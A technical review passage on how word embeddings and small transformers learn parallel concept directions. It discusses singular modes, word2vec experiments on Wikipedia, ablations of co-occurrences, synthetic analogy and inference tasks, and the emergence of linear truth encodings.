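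With enough dimensions, the limit as the penalty goes to zero depends only on which words ever follow which contexts, not on how often. The text therefore affects the limit only through a *support matrix*, which has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context somewhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred table that word and context vectors approximately factorize. Each word's coordinate along a singular direction is its value in that direction times √σ, just as the best word2vec-like embedding uses square roots of the eigenvalues of M*. The centred table is proven to be the right one only for symmetric cases. For other cases, Zhao and Thrampoulidis rely on experiments.

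The table shows what Jiang and colleagues' small problem leaves out. For the words *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, their model has nine kinds of context: one that leaves both concepts open, four that fix either royalty or gender, and four that fix both. With all nine included, the centred table has singular values of √3 for royalty, √3 for gender and 1 for their product. In three or more dimensions, the cosine between the two gender steps is therefore (√3 − 1) / (√3 + 1), or 0.27. The product mode comes entirely from the four contexts that fix both concepts and so allow only one word. Without them, the remaining contexts, which leave at least one concept open, would make the gender steps exactly parallel.

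This may partly explain why the cosines in Jiang and colleagues' simulation were so high. Their vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts, so once each concept had a direction, no dimension was left for product modes.

To study the order of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the next-token loss with a squared error. This makes the model equivalent to the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, so the waiting time for each singular direction is again proportional to 1/σ. The gender and product modes of the four words have the same singular values as the broad and fine distinctions in the animals and plants example. With the same starting strength as in that example, the cosine between the gender steps would peak at about 0.85 before falling to 0.27.

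No such formula exists for the actual next-token loss, because the singular directions influence one another during training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order with this loss but did not derive it. The singular values that ended up largest also began to grow first. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about plants and animals distinguished the two kingdoms by epoch 20 and learned finer categories, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

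They also tested the predicted order on handwritten digits, using a convolutional network and four classes, two of which had ten times as many examples as the others. In the theory, the singular value is 3.16 for separating the two common classes, 2.35 for separating common from rare classes, and 1 for separating the two rare classes. The network first assigned every image to one common class. By step 13 it separated the common classes, by step 55 it confused only the rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no mistakes. This matches the predicted order, but frequency alone could also make rare classes slow to learn, and the digits involve no shared concept directions.

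To test what the directions mean in text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis extracted 10,000 contexts, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, from each of two datasets, TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). Individual singular directions mostly had no clear meaning. But combining the signs of a word's coordinates along the five to seven strongest directions picked out recognizable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. The same method found meaningful groups in the word vectors of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

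These groups are clusters, which do not imply parallel differences. The paper does not measure the cosines between difference vectors as each singular direction enters, which would be a direct test.

The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as the centred table has independent patterns, which can be nearly as many as there are words. Language models have tens of thousands of tokens but usually only a few thousand dimensions or fewer. In a preliminary test on synthetic data with too few dimensions, the model learned the strongest singular directions and dropped the rest, but that test used squared error. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also assume training long enough to approach the limit and a network flexible enough to place every context anywhere. They don't determine how a transformer's architecture changes the result. Because a transformer uses the same weights for all contexts, learning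 about one context moves the vectors of many others, which could make differences more or less parallel.

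## Experiments: word embeddings trained on Wikipedia

The theory of how word embeddings are trained is nearly complete, though no theory yet covers the whole training of a transformer. Karkada and colleagues tested the word embedding theory by training embeddings on English Wikipedia from November 2023. They dropped articles shorter than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words. Their vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words, which make up 87% of that text. Each embedding had 200 dimensions, and each word had a context of up to 32 neighbours.

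They compared five ways of making an embedding from the same text. The first was word2vec with its usual settings, except that it drew one random word for each real neighbour to make the comparison fair. The second was the simplified model, trained on real and random word pairs in the same way as word2vec. The other three required no training. They were the best 200-dimensional compressions, by squared error, of M*, of PMI, and of *positive PMI*, which is PMI with its negative values set to zero.

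| | word2vec | Simplified model | M* compressed | Positive PMI compressed | PMI compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| Word similarity, MEN | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| Word similarity, WordSim353 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

The two similarity tests compare the model's ranking of word pairs with people's, and a score of 1 would mean identical rankings. The analogy scores come from the standard Google questions, but the 10,000-word vocabulary includes only 53% of the analogy pairs, so these percentages are comparable with one another but not with scores from larger vocabularies.

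The simplified model loses about three points to word2vec, and compressing M* loses less than two. These losses are small, given that the two changes make the equations solvable. Positive PMI matches word2vec on word similarity but scores 17 points lower on analogies. An embedding can therefore place related words near one another about as well as word2vec does and still have much weaker parallel structure.

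### What the first modes contain

To see what the embeddings had learned, Karkada and colleagues computed each embedding's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its words spread the most, and listed the words closest to each direction. In the theory, these components are the modes of M*, and training adds them in order of rank.

| Component | word2vec | Simplified model |
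|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | tom, jones, david, frank |
| 2 | government, council, national | government, council, establishment |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built | bay, adjacent, located |
| 11 (word2vec), 10 (simplified) | combat, enemy, offensive | offensive, combat, war |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker | doctor, bar, lives, disc |

The first three components of both word2vec and the simplified model correspond to topics with many Wikipedia articles, namely biography, government and geography. Later components also match, though a topic is occasionally one place higher or lower in one model than in the other. Positive PMI differs early, with names of people in its first two components and government in the third. By the hundredth component, the word lists from word2vec and the simplified model no longer have a topic that a person could name.

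The spectrum of M* probably explains the loss of meaning. In their later study of symmetry, Karkada and colleagues plotted all its eigenvalues for a Wikipedia vocabulary of 25,000 words. Most form a broad bulk around zero with a steep edge, as the eigenvalues of a noisy table would, but many lie beyond the edge. The researchers interpret these as the meaningful part.

The strongest patterns in the word counts concern an article's topic, and none of the top three components is gender, number or tense. A grammatical or relational concept has to come from combining such topic patterns.

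### Which simplification produces the clean steps

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the model learns modes one at a time. In the simplified model, the strengths of the modes followed the calculated curves closely, even in absolute terms. The match was closer than the derivation gave reason to expect, because the theory assumes infinitely small steps from starting weights of nearly zero, while the run used random batches of 100,000 word pairs, a finite learning rate and starting weights of ordinary size. Word2vec's modes grew in a broadly similar way but mixed mildly with one another during training.

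To find the source of the difference, Karkada and colleagues introduced the two simplifications separately. They used a smaller text, 41 million words of contemporary American English and online news, with a 20,000-word vocabulary and 150 dimensions. Replacing the word2vec loss with its quartic approximation hardly changed how the modes grew. Giving all word pairs equal weight, while keeping the original loss, separated the modes cleanly. With the original loss, the weights began to diverge late in training, as is common with logistic losses, but the quartic loss prevented this.

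The approximation that looked mathematically crude is therefore harmless for most of training, and the sharp staircase results from the equal weighting. Ordinary word2vec only approaches equal weighting, so its strong modes should form before its weak ones, but with overlaps and without long pauses in which the embedding contains exactly the first *k* modes.

### Following one relation as modes are added

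To see how topic-like modes add up to a direction for past tense, Karkada and colleagues took the word pairs of one relation at a time, such as *went* and *going*, and computed their difference vectors directly from M*. Each coordinate of an embedding computed this way belongs to one mode, so they could remove modes by deleting columns and see how the difference vectors changed as they restored them.

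A handful of strong modes accounts for most of what the difference vectors of a relation have in common. For *went* minus *going* and similar pairs, several of these modes concern history or change over time, which makes sense for a contrast between past forms and participles.

In the experiments, the *Gram matrix* G = RRᵀ measured how much the pairs in a relation share. Each row of R is the difference vector of one pair, with typically about thirty rows, and the entries of G are the inner products between every two difference vectors. G would have a single nonzero eigenvalue if all the vectors were equal, and many eigenvalues of similar size if they were unrelated.

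For N random vectors in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*, which runs from (1 − √(N/d))² to (1 + √(N/d))² times their average. With 30 pairs and 200 dimensions, random difference vectors would give eigenvalues between 0.38 and 1.92 times the average. In the real Gram matrices, most eigenvalues fall in a similar range, but one is far above it. The average difference vector accounts for more than 90% of this outlier in every category of the benchmark. Each word pair's difference vector thus looks like the sum of a shared vector and a random vector specific to that pair.

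The outlier is much stronger evidence than the shape of the bulk, because there are only thirty eigenvalues and Karkada and colleagues chose the ratio N/d by hand to fit them. The best fit often required far fewer dimensions than the embedding had, which they attribute to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

From the same eigenvalues, they defined a *signal-to-noise ratio*:

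SNR = (largest eigenvalue of G) / (average nonzero eigenvalue of G)

The ratio is easy to convert to a mean cosine. If N difference vectors have equal length, any two of them have cosine c, and G has N nonzero eigenvalues, then the ratio is 1 + (N − 1)c. For thirty pairs, the ratio is 9.7 if the cosine is 0.3 and 3.9 if it is 0.1.

As modes enter, the ratio first rises and then falls, because the strong modes bring in the shared step and the many weak ones that follow mostly add differences specific to each pair of words. For example, in an invented relation with thirty pairs, the shared step has a squared length of 1, of which mode 5 supplies 0.4 and modes 12 and 40 supply 0.3 each. Every mode also adds 0.01 to the squared length of the part specific to each pair.

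| Modes in the embedding | Shared part | Private part | Mean cosine | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 22 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.09 | 3.6 |

The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because the ratio rises almost fivefold between 5 and 40 modes while the difference vectors become less parallel. An embedding with five dimensions allows at most five nonzero eigenvalues, so the largest can be at most five times their average. This limit increases with the number of dimensions until there are as many dimensions as word pairs, and part of any rise in the ratio up to that point comes from the increase. The limit doesn't explain the later fall, because by then the number of nonzero eigenvalues has stopped growing.

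The highest ratio a relation reached roughly predicted its analogy accuracy. This supports the view that analogies work for a relation when a few modes capture its shared step before noise accumulates.

All of these curves come from embeddings of different sizes that Karkada and colleagues computed from a finished table of counts, not from successive moments of a training run. They apply to training only because the theory treats stopping early as equivalent to choosing fewer dimensions. That equivalence is well supported for the simplified model with small starting weights, and it implies that concept directions sharpen, peak and then blur as training continues. The same course is plausible for word2vec itself, where the modes overlap, but a direct test would require measuring the mean cosine at intermediate steps of a run.

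### Why analogy accuracy can stay high

Analogies often still work even as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. For France : Paris :: Japan : Tokyo, the predicted point is Japan + Paris − France. As dimensions are added, the cosine between this point and Tokyo drops steeply, but the cosines between Tokyo and words outside the analogy also drop, because all the words move away from each other. Karkada and colleagues found that the ratio of the first cosine to the largest of the others stayed roughly stable in large embeddings. Tokyo is still the nearest candidate, though it is far from the predicted point.

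Suppose the late modes give each word an independent random position with squared length q. The predicted point combines three words, so its squared distance from Tokyo contains four such random parts and grows by 4q on average. Its squared distance from an unrelated word such as *piano* also grows by 4q on average, but *piano* was already far away in the early modes. Tokyo therefore remains closer on average, although enough noise would sometimes make another word the closest by chance.

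The squared distance from the predicted point to *Japan*, however, is the squared length of Paris − France, which grows by only 2q. With enough noise, *Japan* is closer to the predicted point than *Tokyo* is. The test doesn't show this because it excludes the three question words from the search.

A large embedding can thus reach high accuracy even when its difference vectors are far from parallel. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes embeddings as only weakly encoding linguistic regularities as directions. The paper disputes an explanation by Allen and Hospedales, in which analogies hold whenever a certain paraphrase relation connects the four words, and finds that the required paraphrases do not hold in real data. An explanation of analogies has to account for a regularity that is only approximate, so one that derives exact parallelograms from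 an exact condition may be explaining something that embeddings do not have.

Analogy accuracy rises during training and then plateaus. Under the theory, the concept directions could be deteriorating throughout the plateau, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether they have settled.

### Accuracy by dimension, and the choice of table

Korchinski and colleagues also computed Wikipedia embeddings with many different numbers of dimensions, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and scored each family of analogies in the Google test separately. Accuracy already emerges with few dimensions, and how it changes as dimensions are added depends on the relation. Both observations are consistent with each relation depending on its own small set of strong modes.

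The comparison covered two tables, the raw ratio P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) and its logarithm. The logarithm gave strictly better analogies on average, and its accuracy levelled off in large embeddings. The attribute model predicts this kind of advantage because the logarithm removes the product modes.

The result has another possible explanation. A least-squares compression of raw ratios wastes dimensions on extreme entries, since the squared entry of a pair that co-occurs a thousand times as often as chance is about 440,000 times that of a pair at one and a half times chance. The logarithm shrinks these extremes, so it would help even if there were no product modes. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the modes that spoil the analogies behave like products of two concepts.

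The logarithm does well here, although the compression of PMI scored only 8.4% in the other experiment. The two experiments treat rare pairs differently. Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, so a pair that never co-occurs gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues mention the same adjustment as a way to mitigate the poor performance of plain PMI. The treatment of word pairs that rarely co-occur can thus greatly affect how well an embedding solves analogies.

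### Removing the pairs that exemplify a relation

A simpler explanation of the gender direction would be that the model learns it from sentences such as "the king and the queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. For each of 26 semantic relations, they removed every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, trained a new 300-dimensional embedding, and repeated that relation's analogy questions. Their main text was a 3-billion-word collection of web pages, of which they used 80% for training and kept the rest in reserve. They mostly used CBOW, a faster variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours.

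A stricter version removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so that *king* no longer shared a sentence with *woman* or *uncle* either. Because deleting sentences also leaves less text containing these words, further runs replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones from the reserve, each containing one of the two words.

| Relation | Original text | Pairs removed | Any two words removed | Any two words removed, sentences replaced |
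|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Male and female (*son*, *daughter*) | 48.0% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| Nationality (*Greece*, *Greek*) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
| World capitals (*Oman*, *Muscat*) | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| City and US state (*Toledo*, *Ohio*) | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Name and occupation (*Plato*, *philosopher*) | 45.1% | 41.8% | 12.0% | 34.9% |
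| Average of 6 Google relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 42.7% |
| Average of 20 BATS relations | 18.3% | 16.2% | 13.3% | 16.0% |

On average, the embeddings kept most of their accuracy. For the family relation, the pair test removed about 451,000 sentences, and accuracy fell by six points. Runs on Wikipedia, with 2 billion words, scored slightly higher and lost about as much from removal. The row for names and occupations shows why the removed sentences had to be replaced. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0% when they were only removed, but to 34.9% when other sentences with the same words took their place, so most of the larger drop came from having less text rather than from missing examples of the relation.

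Chiang and colleagues call the overall degradation marginal, which is fair for gender but understates the loss for geography. Accuracy fell by more than a third on world capitals and by nearly half on cities and states. One possible reason is that solving an analogy requires both a shared step and the right partner. Many words in the vocabulary indicate that *queen* is royal and female, but far fewer indicate that Muscat belongs to Oman and not to Yemen, and sentences that mention both Muscat and Oman are among the best evidence. The direction from country to capital could therefore survive the removal while the model confuses neighbouring capitals. Accuracy alone cannot show whether this happened, but comparing the mean cosine before and after removal would.

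### Why the structure survives

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on the co-occurrence table instead of the text. In the logarithmic table for Wikipedia, they set the entry for every word pair in a relation to zero, the value for statistically independent words, and left all other entries unchanged. This is a cleaner intervention, since deleting a sentence also deletes the co-occurrences of all its other words. Analogy accuracy barely dropped, whether they erased the pairs of one family or of all families at once.

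The explanation uses a standard result, *Weyl's inequality*. When one symmetric table is added to another, no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the added table's largest eigenvalue. In the attribute model, a concept's eigenvalue grows in proportion to vocabulary size. Erasing one entry per word changes the table by an amount that grows at most with the square root of vocabulary size, so in a large vocabulary the change is negligible next to the concept's eigenvalue. As long as the eigenvalues of different concepts are far enough apart, the eigenvectors also barely change direction, and the word vectors stay almost the same.

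In a small case of the model, with eight attributes of strength 0.3 and all 256 words, two words that differ only in gender have a PMI of 1.48, which is positive because they share the other seven attributes. Erasing all 128 gender pairs changes 256 of the table's 65,536 entries and moves every eigenvalue up or down by the same 1.48. The gender mode's eigenvalue rises from 79.2 to 80.7. Removing every sentence with a king and his queen would make the gender direction very slightly stronger in this model, because those sentences were evidence that the two words are alike.

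The erasure does add weak modes to the PMI table. The original table has no product modes, but the altered one has 127 that combine gender with other attributes, each with an eigenvalue of 1.48. An embedding with eight dimensions omits them all, and its gender steps are exactly parallel. When an embedding includes all 135 positive modes, the cosine between two gender steps falls to 0.29. Korchinski and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations with eight attributes of random strength. Accuracy was perfect at eight dimensions, whether they erased the pairs of the strongest attribute or the weakest, but it eventually broke down in large embeddings. Accuracy also broke down at high dimension with the altered Wikipedia table.

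If dimension stands for training time, a model trained on text without the example pairs would form the gender direction at the usual time and lose its parallel structure only late in training, as it fits the missing entries in the table. Weak concepts are easier to disrupt because their eigenvalues are smaller and closer to those of their neighbours, so the same erasure can mix them with other modes.

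### Removing the co-occurrences of months

The circle of months survived when all month–month entries of M* were set to the value they would have if the words occurred independently. Like the test by Korchinski and colleagues, this changes the table without deleting any sentences, but it alters the entries in the way that removing all sentences with two months is meant to. It changes only 144 of 625 million entries. The inner products between the resulting month vectors closely approximated the original month–month entries, even though those entries had been replaced in the table.

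Karkada and colleagues traced the missing information to other seasonal words. They scored every word in the vocabulary by how strongly its association with the months varies over the year, then built small tables from the twelve months and some helper words, again with the month–month entries erased. The hundred most seasonal words restored the circle very accurately. The error fell roughly with the square root of the number of helpers, and it fell more slowly when the helpers were picked at random. The number words *one* to *seventeen* did not restore the order at all, so the helpers themselves have to vary with the season.

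As with gender, the erased entries are too few to disturb the strong modes. In an embedding with only those modes, the rest of the seasonal vocabulary determines the months' positions, so the months still form a circle. An embedding with enough dimensions to fit every entry of the table would also reproduce the erased entries, and the months would no longer form a circle.

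## Experiments: small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

Nobody can list all the patterns in real text, so it is hard to find out why a transformer trained on it forms a particular direction. Some researchers therefore make up entities and facts, train a small transformer on text about them, and measure its vectors as it trains. Because they wrote every training example, they can test the model with questions whose answers were not in the training data.

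Such experiments have also found two geometric patterns that are easy to confuse with parallel differences. Two entities are *aligned* if their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a concept is *linearly separable* if a linear probe can pick out the vectors that have it. A model can have any one of the three patterns without the other two.

### How two entities become aligned

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies whether a model can infer a fact that no training example states. The model learns that people rest on chairs, that people rest on sofas, and that sofas are furniture, and is then tested on whether it classifies chairs as furniture. The synthetic version has 100 such groups of facts, with meaningless symbols in place of the words. The theory assumes that all symbols start with perpendicular vectors, so the vectors for *chair* and *sofa* have no similarity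 before training.

The vectors for *sofa* and *chair* become aligned because both words have the same answer, *resting*. Early in training the model is wrong about nearly everything, and gradient descent reduces the error on "people rest on sofas" by moving the vector for *sofa* toward the output weights for *resting*. It moves *chair* toward the same weights for the same reason. Training on the fact that sofas are furniture also moves *sofa*, but not *chair*, toward the weights for *furniture*.

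A rough calculation shows how close the two vectors get. If the training data repeat the facts about resting κ times for each fact about furniture, *chair* moves κ units toward *resting*, while *sofa* moves κ units toward *resting* and one toward *furniture*. The output weights start out random and therefore nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two vectors is about κ/√(κ² + 1). This is 0.71 for κ = 1, 0.95 for κ = 3 and 0.98 for κ = 5. In one-layer transformers, Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94. A 12-layer transformer with the architecture of GPT-2 reached at least 0.97 in all three cases. Both models answered every test question correctly, even at κ = 1.

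The theorem behind this requires a large κ and covers a single attention layer followed by a linear output layer. The two layers are trained one after the other. In this model, alignment causes the inference. If the output layer receives nearly the same vector for *chair* and *sofa*, it gives them nearly the same scores, so what it learns about sofas also applies to chairs.

### Why the order of the facts matters

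The facts can also be split into two training phases. A model that first learns that people rest on chairs and on sofas, and only later that sofas are furniture, infers that chairs are furniture. It fails to infer this if it first learns that people rest on chairs and that sofas are furniture, and only later that people rest on sofas.

| Order of training | One layer: cosine | One layer: success | GPT-2: cosine | GPT-2: success |
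|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 0.92 | 100% | 0.995 | 100% |
| Both facts about resting, then *sofa* is furniture | 0.97 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |
| *Sofa* is furniture and *chair* is for resting, then *sofa* is for resting | 0.001 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.7% |

In the training order that fails, *chair* and *sofa* share no answer during the first phase, so their vectors move in perpendicular directions. The failure in the theorem is partly due to its assumption that the second phase trains only the output layer, which prevents the two vectors from moving closer together. But when Xu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights, its success rate still stayed at the 1% expected from guessing.

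The cosine of 0.43 in that run suggests that the late fact did bring *sofa* closer to *chair*. Perhaps the model had already tied *furniture* to a part of the vector for *sofa* that *chair* lacks. If so, two entities have to be aligned when the model learns the new attribute, and aligning them afterwards does not help. Forgetting could also contribute, since the second phase contains no examples about furniture. The theorem guarantees a low loss on each set of facts at the end of its own phase, but not on both sets at the end of training.

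Inferring chains of facts depends on alignment in the same way. Suppose a model learns that *a* leads to *b* and *b* leads to *c*, and must infer that *a* leads to *c*. In training, *b* is the answer in one fact and the subject in the other, and nothing links the two roles. Xu and colleagues added examples in which *b* leads to itself. The subjects *a* and *b* then share an answer and align, with a cosine of 0.96 in GPT-2, and the model got 99.7% of the chains right. Without these examples, the cosine was 0.02 and the model got none right.

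### The order effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues tested the effect in ordinary language by further training three pretrained models on everyday facts written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the success rate, with the cosine between the two entities in brackets.

| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | New attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
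| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

Learning the shared property last gave the lowest success rate in all three models, by at least 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that training order matters outside the toy setting. The absolute success rates are less informative, because these models had almost certainly already been trained on text about chairs and furniture.

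The evidence about geometry is weaker. In Llama, the training order with the highest cosine did not have the highest success rate. In Qwen-3-8B, the cosines between full vectors hardly differed across training orders. Xu and colleagues attribute this to components unrelated to the task that all the vectors share, so they kept only the strongest 20% of the activations in the model's feedforward layers. The expected ranking then appeared. Because they adopted this measure after the original one failed to separate the training orders, the result needs confirmation on other models.

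In every experiment, the researchers changed which facts the model saw or when it saw them. This changed alignment and success together, so it cannot show that one caused the other in a large model. A direct test would be to separate the vectors of *chair* and *sofa* in a trained model and check whether the inference then fails. The results also do not require parallel differences. *Chair* and *sofa* end up close together, but the study does not compare the difference between their vectors with the differences between other pairs.

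### Matching two categories

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a task that does require a shared step. It resembles the analogy between the solar system and the atom, in which different entities have the same relations, with the sun attracting a planet as the nucleus attracts an electron. A model that has learned the relations in both systems, and that *planet* corresponds to *electron*, should be able to infer that *sun* corresponds to *nucleus*.

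The default version has 20 entities in two categories of ten. Each ordered pair in one category gets one of 10,000 relation labels at random, and the corresponding pair in the other category gets the same label. The model sees three kinds of sequence:

- An entity, a relation and a second entity state a single fact.
- An entity, two relations and a final entity state a chain of two facts.
- An entity, a special mapping token and an entity from the other category state that the two entities correspond.

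Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. The model was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 128 dimensions.

The model first learned the training facts, then completed new chains, and only later found new correspondences. This order is clear, but the default test is small. It has ten entities in each category and therefore ten correspondences, so each correspondence is a tenth of the total. The results are averaged over three runs. The ability to find new correspondences also appeared in larger versions with 100 entities.

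### Dirichlet energy and the order of events

To follow the geometry, Minegishi and colleagues used *Dirichlet energy*, which measures how far apart the connected points of a network lie:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and A(i, j) is 1 if i and j are counterparts in the two categories and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. It fell substantially before the model began to find new correspondences. The mapping token's attention to the preceding entity also tended to rise beforehand.

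Energy can be low even when the differences are not parallel. In the exact parallelogram of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* at the start of this report, each gender step has length 2, so the energy is 4 + 4 = 8, counting each pair once. In the arrangement with close pairs, the steps are perpendicular, but their lengths are 0.5 and 1, so the energy is 1.25. Energy also depends on scale, so doubling every coordinate quadruples it. Minegishi and colleagues note that embeddings can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, which raises the energy slightly.

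A separate measure of the shared step is the cosine between the mapping token's embedding and the difference between the target's unembedding and the source's embedding. If this cosine is high for every pair, the differences must be roughly parallel. When they all have cosine c with the token and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between any two of them is c², so a value of 0.7 would correspond to about 0.5. This measure rose at the same time as the model's success.

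Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model adds the mapping token's vector to the source entity and lands near the target. The simultaneous rise in cosine and accuracy fits this account but is weak evidence about cause. A model that solves the task this way has to bring the target's unembedding close to the sum, so the cosine rises as the answers improve. The earlier fall in energy is more informative about timing, though something else could have produced both the alignment and the later success.

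Counterparts share relation labels, much as related words in Wikipedia share neighbours, and this probably makes them alike in the same way as in a word embedding. The gradient argument about *chair* and *sofa* does not directly explain why counterparts move together, because counterparts do not share answers. A relation that leads to one entity in the first category leads to that entity's counterpart in the second.

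### What makes correspondences easier or harder to learn

If shared labels bring counterparts together, the labels need to be specific, and the results fit this. The model never learned to find new correspondences with 100 relation labels. With that many labels and ten entities in a category, the label on a given pair has a 56% chance of also occurring on a pair that starts from another entity, compared with under 1% for 10,000 labels. The model also failed to learn this when many of the relation facts were removed, or when 90% of the correspondences were held back. Giving some pairs in the second category the wrong label made the model steadily worse. Chains remained easy even when many relation facts were missing.

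Training settings also affected the results. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, made correspondences appear earlier at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1. At a strength of 1, the model still learned chains, but correspondences never appeared. Models with 64 dimensions almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 were more likely to, and 512 dimensions made the task harder again. Deeper models did worse at the default learning rate, and a four-layer model showed little alignment between categories. However, Minegishi and colleagues got strong results from deep models at other learning rates, so the poor results don't show that depth itself prevents alignment.

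The model can also lose this ability. With 1,000 relation labels, it learned to find correspondences, but the probability it gave to the right answer later declined while the Dirichlet energy rose. Weight decay was zero in these runs, so it cannot be the cause. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that fitting the training data more and more closely disrupts the alignment. Theories of word embeddings and linear networks predict something similar, with differences becoming more parallel at first and then less parallel as the model learns weaker patterns. However, Dirichlet energy is a different measure, and nobody has shown that the same process explains both results.

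The mapping token makes the task easier than most real analogies, which have no such signal. In a variant without the token, the model had to complete a group of entities in one category to match a group in the other. It still learned to do this, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower level.

### The same signs across the layers of trained models

Minegishi and colleagues looked for alignment in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They put the whole puzzle in the prompt: a few relations between numbered entities in two categories, one stated correspondence, and a question about another. The smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.74, but only 0.27 when the prompt used the symbols of the synthetic task. With those symbols, it gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.41.

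In both models, as the Dirichlet energy between counterparts fell in the later layers, the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in natural language.

These measurements track changes across the layers of finished models rather than across training steps. They show that a trained model can bring counterparts together while it processes a prompt, but not when in training it acquired this ability. The evidence is also mostly correlational. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their mechanism in general and leave direct changes to the internal vectors to future work.

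### Why a model would represent truth

Probes can separate true statements from false ones along a "truth direction" in many language models, even though the statements concern unrelated subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small training task that produces such a direction.

Each training sequence consists of two statements, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. "True" therefore only means that a subject appears with its usual attribute. Because the two statements are true or false together, a model can predict the second attribute better if it can detect whether the first statement is true. After "France, Paris, Japan" it should put nearly all its probability on *Tokyo*, but after "France,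 Lima, Japan" it should spread its probability across all the attributes.

If there are many attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true lowers the average loss on the last token by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 for ρ = 0.5, 0.056 for ρ = 0.99, 0.008 for ρ = 0.999 and zero for ρ = 1, so a model gains less by detecting false sequences when they are rarer.

The task assumes that false statements cluster in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is indirect because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as false.

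### Memorizing first, separating later

The main experiments used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a transformer with one attention layer, 256 dimensions and no feedforward layer. With ρ = 0.99, the model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point, it gave the correct attribute in the second statement a probability close to 1 even when the first statement was false. Truth was not yet linearly separable.

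Separability appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen around a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. The delay makes sense because the model can recognize a false attribute only once it has learned the true one. The direction and the behaviour appeared together, which suggests that the model uses the direction, but the timing alone does not prove it.

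Raising ρ delayed the second phase. It still occurred at ρ = 0.999, where a false sequence appears only about once in eight batches, but not at ρ = 1. The shrinking gain in loss would explain why the phase comes later as ρ rises, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave a theory of the exact timing to future work.

At ρ = 1, whether a truth direction forms depends on attention. In a simplified model with attention always spread evenly over the sequence, a truth direction formed even though the model had never seen a false statement. When the model could learn where to attend, it soon concentrated on the current subject and ignored the first statement, which doesn't help it predict the last word when every statement is true. The information needed to judge the first statement then never reached the position where the model predicts the last word.

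### What normalization contributes

Whether a statement is true depends on the combination of its subject and attribute, not on either alone. France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo are true, while France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris are false. If the attention layer only adds a subject vector and an attribute vector, the results for the two true statements have the same total as those for the two false ones. Any linear score then has the same average over both groups, so no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones. In the terms used for word embeddings and linear networks, truth is a product mode of subject and attribute, and a plain sum contains no product modes.

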